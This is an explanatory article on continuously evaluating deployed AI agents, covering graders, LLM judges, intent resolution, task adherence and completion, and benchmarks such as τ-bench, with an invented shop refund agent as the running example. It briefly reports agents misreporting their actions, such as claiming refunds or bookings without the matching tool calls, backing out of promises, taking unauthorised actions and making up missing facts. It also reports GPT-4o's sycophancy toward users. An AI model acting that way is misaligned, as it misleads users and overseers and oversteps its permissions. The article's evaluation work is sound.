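# Continuous evaluation of deployed AI agents: user intent, task adherence, tool use and human review

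## What does it mean to evaluate an AI agent continuously?

Continuous evaluation means automatically scoring a sample of an AI agent's real interactions while the agent is in use. It supplements the tests that a company runs before launch. These agents combine a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT, with software that lets the model look up and change information, for example by searching an order database, issuing a refund or closing a support ticket. Because such an agent changes records as well as writing replies, the company has to check whether the agent understood the request and acted correctly, and a polite, fluent reply is poor evidence of either.

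### An agent and one of its runs

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one, while in an agent the model chooses the next step itself.

An AI agent runs in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model the conversation so far, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The software executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer, pauses for a person's decision or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

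Customer support suits agents well, so the example throughout is the support agent of an invented online shop. The agent has five tools: verify_identity checks that the customer owns the account, get_order fetches an order, submit_refund sends money back, get_refund_status checks whether the refund went through, and create_replacement ships a new item. The shop instructs the agent to check identity first, to refund only within 30 days of delivery, and to get a person's approval for any refund above $100.

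A customer writes, "Please sort out the kettle that arrived broken." The agent asks for an email address and order number, then calls verify_identity, which returns a match. It calls get_order and finds that the order was for a $45 kettle, delivered nine days ago. "Sort out" could mean a refund or a new kettle, so the agent asks which the customer wants, and the customer chooses a refund. The agent calls submit_refund for $45, calls get_refund_status to confirm that the payment went through, and tells the customer that the refund is complete. Only the call to submit_refund changed the shop's payment records.

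The trace of such a run is its full record, with every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards, here a $45 refund in the payment database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains the difference with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. The refund agent could fail the same way if submit_refund timed out and the agent still told the customer that the money was on its way. Its reply would read the same as one sent after a successful refund.

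A grader is anything that scores a trace or an outcome. Code can check exact facts, such as whether the database holds one refund of $45 for this order. An LLM judge, a language model prompted with a rubric, can score qualities that no simple rule captures, such as whether the explanation was clear. However, it makes errors. Human reviewers can apply expert judgement to hard cases, but they are slow and expensive.

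Most evaluations combine several kinds of grader. Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. A rubric covers empathy and clarity, a database check confirms that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, and a third grader requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund at most $100 and send a confirmation message, all within ten turns. A team can require every grader to pass, or add up weighted scores and set a threshold. With weighted scores, an agent that skips the identity check can still pass if its tone is warm enough.

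### Why one test before launch is not enough

An agent that gets the same request twice may handle it differently each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, on work similar to the kettle case. They ran 15 models five times on each of 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and on each of a set of general assistant tasks. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Runs still differed because of factors such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing server load.

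The paper measures outcome consistency for a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly predictable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better than their predecessors.

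Results also vary between runs on longer jobs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five recent models five times each on 50 professional tasks. The share of tasks whose result changed between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 68 of 180 recorded passes did not hold across five runs. The measured share can itself vary. In a separate round of runs on the 87 tasks from which the 50 came, Sonnet's share was 25%.

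Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 coding runs and found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between an optimistic score, which requires one success in several attempts, and a pessimistic one, which requires every attempt to succeed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same set-up, more than to all the differences between set-ups combined.

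Variation between runs is only a reason to repeat the tests, which a team can do before launch. If the refund agent handles broken kettles correctly 75% of the time, it could easily pass a single test, but twenty runs will probably reveal the problem. Repeating the tests won't show how the agent handles requests that nobody thought to include.

Customers constantly send requests that a prepared test may not include. A test is likely to contain "I want a refund for my kettle" but less likely to contain "please sort out", or a message from someone who received the kettle as a present and cannot pass an identity check on the buyer's account. Wording alone can affect performance. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task in five equivalent ways, some models became much less accurate, while others were largely unaffected.

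The agent and its surroundings also change after launch. *Generally Available* (skohlmeier, 2026), written for Microsoft, lists model updates, edits to prompts, and drift in the documents an agent retrieves, all of which can alter the agent's behaviour without any change to the company's own code. At the shop, the model's supplier might release an update in the same week that a colleague rewrites the returns policy and the warehouse renames a field in its order system. The renamed field may cause the least trouble, because most models in tests by Rabanser and colleagues coped well with altered data formats and with tools that failed at random, although those tests covered only some of the changes that occur in practice.

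A well-documented case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to cut long waits.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
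- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of the code.

The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. A test that runs a conversation without pauses can't trigger a fault that appears only after an hour of inactivity, but shop customers often leave a conversation for that long. A better release test might have caught the problem with the instruction about short replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

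Live data can mislead too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. ChatGPT was a chatbot, not an agent, but the release process was similar. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the prepared evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of real users. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday. None of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and signals from the trial users, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, were a poor way to detect it because people often like being agreed with.

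The case for monitoring an agent in use is strong, but it depends on what the graders measure. Anthropic learned of its problem from complaints, which it struggled at first to distinguish from ordinary user feedback.

### Release tests and continuous evaluation

A release test runs the agent on prepared tasks before a new version reaches users. The software company LangChain calls this offline evaluation and uses the term online evaluation for scoring real interactions. Microsoft defines continuous evaluation as scoring production traffic "at a sampled rate", and distinguishes it from scheduled evaluation, in which a team re-runs a fixed test set at intervals after launch. A scheduled re-run can detect that a supplier's model update broke something, but it can't detect new kinds of requests because the test set doesn't change.

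The person who writes a release test knows the right answer. They set up a fictional database, decide what it should contain when the agent finishes, and use code to compare the expected and actual contents. Nobody has written down the right answer for a live user's message. Anthropic counts this lack of ground truth among the main weaknesses of production monitoring, along with the fact that problems reach users before the company learns of them. Code can still check some things on live traffic, such as whether the agent called verify_identity before submit_refund. Continuous evaluation relies on LLM judges for much of the rest, and those results can be no more reliable than the judges.

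Microsoft addresses the gap between the two settings by using the same graders in both, so that, according to skohlmeier, a score means the same thing before and after launch. This is sensible, but the mix of cases can still differ. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of ordinary requests correctly and 60% of requests that arrive after the 30-day limit. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 77.5%. If only one live request in ten is late, it scores 91.5% in production, even though the agent has not improved.

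Methods for continuous evaluation are still unsettled. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment, reviewed the literature, and found repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

### Three metrics, and the difference between results and steps

Much of the vocabulary for scoring agents comes from Microsoft. *Unlocking the Power of Agentic Applications* (Liu, 2025), published on 4 April 2025, announced new metrics for Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Intent resolution measured whether the agent identified what the user wanted, task adherence whether it kept to its assigned task, and tool call accuracy whether it chose the right tools and gave them the right parameters. Response completeness compared the answer with a known correct one. All four used a language model as the judge. Ten days later,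 another Microsoft post, *Evaluating Agentic AI Systems* (AlexandreLevret, 2025), presented the first three as the key metrics.

The metrics' names have changed less than their definitions. In that second post, task adherence measured whether the final response satisfied the user's request. Microsoft's current documentation, *Agent evaluators*, defines it as following rules and procedures, and uses a separate metric, task completion, for whether the request was completed. Anyone comparing an old task adherence score with a new one should check which definition each score uses.

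Microsoft's current documentation lists nine metrics in two groups. System evaluation covers the end result and includes intent resolution, task adherence and task completion. Process evaluation covers the individual steps and includes tool call accuracy. The groups overlap, because judging task adherence requires looking at what the agent did along the way. If the refund agent sends back $45 without checking who is asking, and the person happens to be the real customer, the database ends up as it should and the breach appears only in the trace.

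There is some disagreement about how closely to grade an agent's steps. Anthropic advises teams to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers missed. Its example is a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, got the customer a better result, and failed the test as written. An airline might see this differently, because when a company has rules about money and identity, following certain steps is part of the task.

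*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work in simulated customer-records software, offers a workable compromise. Each task has only the checks that matter to it, and the benchmark separates the outcome from the agent's actions and from its compliance with policy. A forbidden action counts against the agent even if the tool rejected it, so a refund agent that tried to pay out $140 without approval would fail even if the payment system blocked the attempt. The same approach would require the agent to check identity before it touches an order, but would let it ask about a refund or a replacement before or after it looks up the kettle.

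## Did the agent understand what the user wanted?

Intent resolution measures how well an agent identified what the user wanted, such as whether a user who asked it to "sort out" the kettle wanted a refund or a replacement. Some definitions also require the agent to have dealt with the request, so the same conversation can pass under one definition and fail under another.

### How a judge scores intent

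Microsoft publishes the full prompt for one version of its intent judge in *IntentResolutionEvaluator.cs*, a source file in its libraries for the .NET programming platform. The judge receives the conversation so far, the agent's latest reply with any tool calls, and the definitions of the available tools. It must assess how accurately the agent identified the user's underlying need and how completely the reply addressed the request. It outputs the intent the agent appears to have perceived, the user's actual intent, whether the agent detected that intent, whether the reply resolved it, and a score from 1 to 5.

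The prompt illustrates each score with a reply to the question "How do I bake a chocolate cake?":

| Score | Reply | Intent detected | Intent resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks about smartphones | No | No |
| 2 | Mentions that cake involves ingredients | No | No |
| 3 | Gives the bare steps: preheat, mix, bake | Yes | No |
| 4 | Adds a temperature, the main ingredients and a baking time, but no quantities | Yes | No |
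| 5 | Gives a full recipe | Yes | Yes |

A threshold then turns the score into a pass or a fail. In Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)*, which documents the company's Python tools, the default threshold is 3, and a score equal to the threshold passes. The replies that score 3 and 4 in the table would therefore pass, even though they are marked as unresolved in the prompt's examples. A team that wants to count only resolved requests has to raise the threshold to 5 or use the true-or-false field.

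The same documentation credits an agent for asking clarifying questions and for reminding users what it can and cannot do, but the published .NET prompt has no score level for either. If the refund agent asks, "Would you like a refund or a new kettle?", it has not yet resolved anything, and the cake examples don't show the judge how to score that reply. They also don't show how to score the agent's reply when a customer asks it to phone the courier. The agent has no tool for that, so the best it can do is say so and offer what help it can. A team that uses this metric should add examples of both cases to the rubric.

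### Identified, or also fulfilled?

Microsoft's own definitions of this metric differ. The April 2025 post by AlexandreLevret defines it as whether the agent's initial actions reflect a correct understanding of the user's need. In Microsoft's current documentation, a table defines it as whether the agent identified the intent, while the list just below also requires the agent to have addressed it. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a study of Microsoft's judges, defines it as whether the agent identified and fulfilled the intent.

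Suppose the refund agent asks which remedy the customer wants and the customer chooses a refund. The agent calls submit_refund, the call times out, and the agent explains that it could not complete the payment. This conversation passes if the metric covers only identifying the customer's intent, but fails if it also covers fulfilling that intent, because the customer has not received the refund. Under the published prompt, the conversation might well score 3 (intent detected but not resolved), which passes at the default threshold.

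A lucky guess is harder to catch, because one good score isn't enough to tell whether the agent understood the customer or just does the same thing every time. If the agent refunds $45 without asking, and the customer did want a refund, the conversation passes under either definition. But if 30 in every 100 customers who write "sort out" want a new kettle, an agent that always refunds will get those 30 wrong.

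For a team that already measures task completion, it is probably more useful for the intent score to measure only whether the agent identified what the user wanted. If the score also depends on completing the task, a payment timeout lowers both scores, and the team could end up looking for a comprehension problem in an agent that understood the request.

### Requests that are hard to score

Whether a request is ambiguous depends on what else the agent knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not settle which actions the user intended. "Sort out the kettle" is underspecified at the start of a conversation, but much clearer if the customer mentioned earlier that they had already bought another one. A judge therefore needs the same context as the agent, including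 the order record.

This definition also helps identify needless questions, which ask the customer about a choice that the conversation or the order record already settles. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators* includes a sample rubric for a restaurant booking agent that rewards it for pursuing the right workflow without unnecessary clarification. For the refund agent, a workable rule would be to give a question full credit when the possible answers lead to different tool calls and nothing in the record settles the choice.

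Users also change their minds. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) built *AgentChangeBench*, a set of 2,835 task sequences in which the user's goal shifts partway through, and measured both whether agents succeeded and how long they took to recover. They concluded that high accuracy does not imply robustness to changing goals. Microsoft's prompt tells the judge to focus on the last intent, which works when a customer asks for a refund and then says, "Actually, just send a new one." It works less well when a customer asks for a refund and then for a change of delivery address as well, because a judge that focuses on the address may overlook a missing refund.

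What a user asks for sometimes conflicts with what they evidently need. A customer might ask for a replacement kettle to give as a birthday present on Saturday, but delivery takes six days. Calling create_replacement would fulfil the request, but the kettle would arrive too late. Microsoft's prompt uses the user's "underlying need" to describe understanding and the user's "request" to describe resolution, and gives no rule for when the two conflict. A rubric should reward the agent for giving the delivery date and letting the customer choose.

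### One turn or the whole conversation

A judge can score each of the agent's replies separately or give one verdict on the whole conversation. Scoring by turn shows where a problem occurred, but the average can be misleading. If the refund agent sends five replies and in one of them ships a new kettle to a customer who had chosen a refund, 80% of its turns pass, but the customer would call the conversation a failure. A reply that only asks for an order number may also score badly because it resolves nothing, even if the conversation ends well.

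A judge can score a single turn and still see the earlier ones. kaiqi gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris and then asking, "Will it be sunny there tomorrow?" A judge that receives only the second question may find the agent's reply about Paris irrelevant. At the shop, "Can you refund it?" causes the same difficulty if the kettle was mentioned three messages earlier. Even with the full history, intent is one of the harder things for an LLM judge to score, and in kaiqi's study the judges agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

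An evaluator can take the user's reaction into account only by judging the conversation after it ends. If the agent refunds the kettle and the customer writes, "No, I meant the toaster," the misunderstanding is obvious, even though the agent's reply may have looked fine when it was sent.

One metric for whole conversations, described in *Agentic overview* by the monitoring company Splunk, checks whether the agent accomplished all of the user's goals. It would catch the forgotten refund in the two-request example. Another, described in Splunk's *User Intent Change*, flags a significant shift in the user's main goal. That flag helps to find conversations worth reading, but a customer changing their mind doesn't necessarily mean the agent did badly.

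### How agents handle incomplete requests

In 2026, several research groups tested agents on tasks after removing some of the information from the instructions or making it vague. Because they started with complete instructions, they knew exactly what the agent needed to find out.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks across nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. In one task, the instruction to return the Nike shirt bought on January 15 was changed to "return the shirt I bought last week", even though the order history contained several shirts. Some other tasks were impossible as stated, such as forwarding an email to an address that did not exist. Others required the user's approval before a costly step. A language model played the user and revealed a missing fact only when the agent asked about it. To succeed, the agent had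 to ask the necessary questions and leave the apps in the right state.

The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks, and one built on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%. On a less strict measure that counts only the final state of the apps, the GPT-5.5 agent reached 78.1% when the prompt included all the missing facts and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in getting information from the user rather than in operating the apps.

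Asking more questions did not reliably help. On tasks where agents reached the right final state, they had asked all the necessary questions, and 80% to 91% of their questions were necessary. On failed tasks, they asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of their questions were irrelevant. Some agents never noticed that information was missing, and others noticed but made it up. Still others asked a good question, received a clear answer, and then forgot a requirement from the original request. Evaluators could easily miss that last failure if their score gives credit simply for asking.

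In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents needed to ask the user a question by deleting one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and running agents on each altered version several times. If the agents always failed, the missing detail was critical, and if they reliably succeeded, it was harmless. They then selected 285 versions and compared agents with and without a tool for asking the user.

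On the 100 versions that involved general tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It had solved all of the original tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more questions per run. A shop would prefer Sonnet's habits on these tasks because it gained as much with fewer questions. On software repairs, however, GPT-5.2 asked often and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing.

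Instructions can change how often an agent asks questions. When the system prompt told Sonnet that the user was ready to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When the prompt described a busy executive who should not be disturbed, it asked 124, and the improvement in its average score for partial progress fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. But telling a model to ask less often does not teach it which questions matter. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models relying on prompts alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper proposed training models instead, with one reward for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely and another for asking only when a request is ambiguous.

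The largest of these experiments, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested different kinds of missing information separately. It made six altered versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, the context or the rules were either vague or missing. It ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tool calls), for 20,160 runs in total.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
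|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is less bad than it looks, because the researchers scored every run against the original rules, including those they had removed. An agent could therefore fail for breaking a rule it had never received. Still, agents could have asked for permission and seldom did. If the shop forgot to tell its agent about the $100 approval limit, the agent would probably refund $140 without asking. The customer would get the refund they wanted, so an intent metric would record a success.

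Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered their questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate the effect of answering, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the same system's average on the complete task. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking success with a vague goal, which rose from 25.0% to 31.6%. Missing goals probably gained more because agents had to stop and ask, whereas a vague goal gave them something to guess at. Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail entirely could prompt them to ask.

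The rankings also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth of the five models on incomplete ones. A shop that tested models only on clearly worded requests could easily choose the wrong one.

### What users' reactions reveal

With live traffic, a company has to infer misunderstandings from what users do next, and every available signal has other possible causes.

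Users' corrections are the most informative signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users who rephrased a request, pointed out an error, supplied a correction or asked for something missing. They labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a log of everyday chatbot use. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them, and praise was rare. A signal this common is of little use for finding the bad conversations. It was also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It is a small and now old model, so a newer one would probably do better.

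A correction may also contain information that the agent could not have had. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe was a reasonable answer to the original question. The researchers used a language model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that would apply to everyone asking the same question. Human checkers agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. If a shop counts every correction as a misunderstanding, it will blame the agent in many cases where the customer only added a detail.

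Users' corrections are still valuable, because they can expose problems that an automated judge overlooks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. When only the revision made with feedback had worked, an LLM judge chose it over the other just 34% of the time. These figures are rough, because the automatic check for whether a revision had worked agreed poorly with human labels on these conversations. The check agreed well with people in a test where the researchers had planted the errors, but the judge chose correctly only 54.6% of the time for the stronger model's revisions. It seems unwise to dismiss a user's correction because a judge scored the agent well.

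Silence is much harder to interpret. Intercom, which sells a customer-support agent called Fin, bills for a resolution when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help, as its staff explained in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. That rule covers both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up. The live-chat company Comm100 puts visitors who leave before fully explaining what they want in a separate category, according to *How does chat resolution status in AI Insights work*, but it also counts a chat as resolved when the answer could have solved the problem and the visitor never confirmed that it did.

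A customer who says thanks may still need help. In the Intercom forum thread *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, aestandante complained that customers who replied "okay thanks" were often not finished, and a member of Intercom's support team confirmed that Fin can treat such a reply as a confirmed resolution and close the conversation. People also say "okay thanks" just to acknowledge a message. For example, a customer who writes it after the refund agent confirms their identity is still waiting for the refund.

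A thumbs-down may express displeasure at a policy. A customer who asks for a refund 40 days after delivery may well click it when the agent correctly refuses, even though the agent understood the request perfectly. Approval can mislead too. Liu and colleagues read messages that had earned praise and found many from users who were pleased that the model had complied with an inappropriate request. Splunk's measure of user satisfaction, *Conversation Quality*, looks at tone and conversational flow and not at whether the task succeeded, so an agent that politely refunds the wrong item could score well.

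A request for a human is also an ambiguous sign that the agent misunderstood. Some customers ask for one in their first message, and at this shop a person must approve any refund above $100. A request that comes just after the customer has explained the same problem twice is better evidence of a misunderstanding.

One way to check silent endings is to count how many customers come back. In a forum post, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom customer asked for a report on people who open a new conversation within a set period after Fin marks one as resolved. Another user, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raised the problem of people who return through another channel. Someone whose refund never arrived may phone the shop instead of reopening the chat, so the shop would have to match its phone and chat records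 to notice. Some customers will decide that a $45 refund is not worth a second attempt, and the count will miss them even if the records are matched.

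## Did the agent finish the task and keep to its instructions?

Task completion measures whether the agent fully delivered the result the user asked for. Task adherence measures whether it kept to its instructions, procedures and policy limits. The shop's refund agent can pass one and fail the other, as these four cases show.

| | The agent kept to the rules | The agent broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
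| Refund paid | It checks identity and refunds a $45 kettle nine days after delivery. Completion passes, adherence passes. | It refunds a $140 coffee machine without a person's approval. Completion passes, adherence fails. |
| No refund paid | It declines a refund 40 days after delivery and explains the limit. Completion fails, adherence passes. | It opens an order without checking identity, the payment times out, and it gives up. Both fail. |

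Only the adherence score catches the problem in the coffee machine case, because the customer is happy and the payment database shows the refund they wanted. The late refund request fails on completion even though the agent followed the shop's instructions. This is because Microsoft defines completion as producing a usable deliverable that meets all the user's requirements, and the customer didn't get a refund.

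A valid claim can end up in the same cell as the late request. If submit_refund times out and the agent tells the customer, the conversation fails on completion and passes on adherence, so the two scores are the same for a correct refusal and a broken payment system. Scoring completion also rewards an agent for paying refunds the shop doesn't owe. If one request in ten arrives after the 30-day limit, an agent that makes no mistakes scores 90% on completion, and it could only score higher by paying those late claims.

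A team can avoid this by comparing each result with what the rules allow instead of what the user wanted. *FraudBench* (2026) takes this approach to test banking agents against callers who try to trick them. To succeed, an agent may have to refuse the caller or pass the case to a person.

### Checking the result

The best evidence of completion is usually the state of the records after the run. For the kettle, code can check that the payment database holds exactly one refund of $45 for that order. It can also check that the agent did not ship a replacement as well, which is easy to forget. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, describes models that carried out the expected actions correctly and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

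An agent's statement that it made a refund is not evidence that the refund exists. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on simulated customer-service tasks. They found that GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to do something once the user had confirmed it, but then never made the tool call. They also found that, on airline tasks, agents' claims about their actions matched their tool calls in 96% of runs for Kimi-K2-Thinking, 93% for GPT-5 and 79% for Mistral-Large-3.

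An agent may also break a promise. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then backed out. A judge that read only the conversation would have seen a satisfactory reply.

Teams can easily give a judge too little evidence. Microsoft's evaluators accept plain text as well as full traces, and one of its sample rows pairs a request to book a flight with the agent's reply that it has booked it. A judge that receives that row has no evidence of the booking except the agent's claim. On live traffic, the shop could write a short program that finds every conversation in which the agent announced a refund and checks for a matching payment. This check doesn't need a prepared right answer, but it doesn't show whether the customer was entitled to the money.

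For agents that write software, the equivalent check is to run tests on the code. Anthropic describes SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and passes a repair only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Agents that operate websites need a similar check of the site's backend, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order exists.

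Some tasks have no single correct end state. If a customer asks why the warranty doesn't cover limescale, the agent has to give an explanation, and a team has to write a rubric listing what a good explanation contains. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. An answer that is wrong on the main point can still earn credit on a rubric for many minor virtues. One legal benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis therefore gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication, even if the work meets every criterion.

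Partial credit helps developers see where runs fail. In Anthropic's view, an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately, and partial scores show that difference. But the customer gets no money in either case, so it makes sense to keep partial scores for development and report completion to the business as a plain yes or no.

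Outcome checks can contain errors. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

### A simulated shop with a known right answer

The best-known tests of whether an agent completes a task while following rules are the τ-bench family. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. The shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants, consult the policy and make the right changes.

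In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check is worth 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so an agent that makes the right return but omits a figure scores 0.

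Checking the database at the end of a task only works if each task has a single correct end state. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with an agent and inspected those it rarely or never solved, looking for ambiguous instructions. The check doesn't cover the conversation or what the agent looks up, so it misses any broken rule that doesn't change the database. They acknowledged this, and gave the example of an agent that issues a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. In their first experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. They also proposed a measure of repeated success, called pass^k.

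τ²-bench extended τ-bench with a telephone company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to talk them through steps on their phones. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added spoken conversations and a bank with 698 internal documents, and corrected many of the older tasks. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) focuses on building agents.

Strong models now do well on the older tasks, but their scores should be interpreted with care. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and found two faults in the English version. About 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use. The second fault was that when a model returned an empty or malformed response, the software retried it and eventually left the run out of the average. The table shows how scores on the English tasks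 changed when the researchers counted those runs as failures.

| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Retail, original → corrected | Telecom, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% → 87.3% | 84.5% → 81.3% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% → 86.7% | 88.3% → 88.9% | 99.7% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 50.9% | 98.7% → 52.0% |

Under the original scoring, the smallest model in the table had the best airline result, because it returned nothing in half of its runs and the software left those runs out of the score. The invalid tasks mattered more for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the valid airline tasks but only 27.8% of the six that needed repair, so its overall score was in the eighties mostly because of faults in the test. The first version of the test was worse. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists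 known problems in 24 of that version's 50 tasks, including contradictory policies and wrong answer keys.

Agents have more room to improve on the banking tasks, which require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. At launch in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of them. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 close behind. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, since the best score at launch was only about 40% even when the researchers gave the agent the documents it needed.

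An agent that scores well in a simulated shop may not do as well in a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human users.

### How a judge decides whether the agent kept to its instructions

Code can enforce or check some rules, for example by comparing the date of a refund with the date of delivery. However, a tool will often accept a call that the policy forbids. If the shop's payment system doesn't enforce the 30-day limit, it will pay a refund on day 40. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business software, distinguishes between operations that are technically available and those that are appropriate.

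For rules that need interpretation, an LLM judge compares the agent's instructions with what the agent did. The instructions usually come from the system message, the text that the software sends to the model with every conversation. Microsoft's adherence judge uses the system message and the earlier steps of the run, and returns a pass or a fail. But developers can leave the system message out of the data they supply. Without it, a judge can't check the agent against rules such as the shop's 30-day limit on refunds, so a pass is little evidence that the agent followed its instructions.

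Cao and colleagues break adherence into four comparisons, and each can catch a different mistake by the refund agent:

- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the rules. Refunding $140 without approval fails.
- Policy faithfulness compares what the agent said about the rules with the rules themselves. Telling a customer that they have 60 days to claim fails, even if the refund was within 30.
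- Execution consistency compares the agent's claims about its actions with its tool calls.
- Data faithfulness compares the facts in its messages with the results from its tools. Quoting a price of $54 for the $45 kettle fails.

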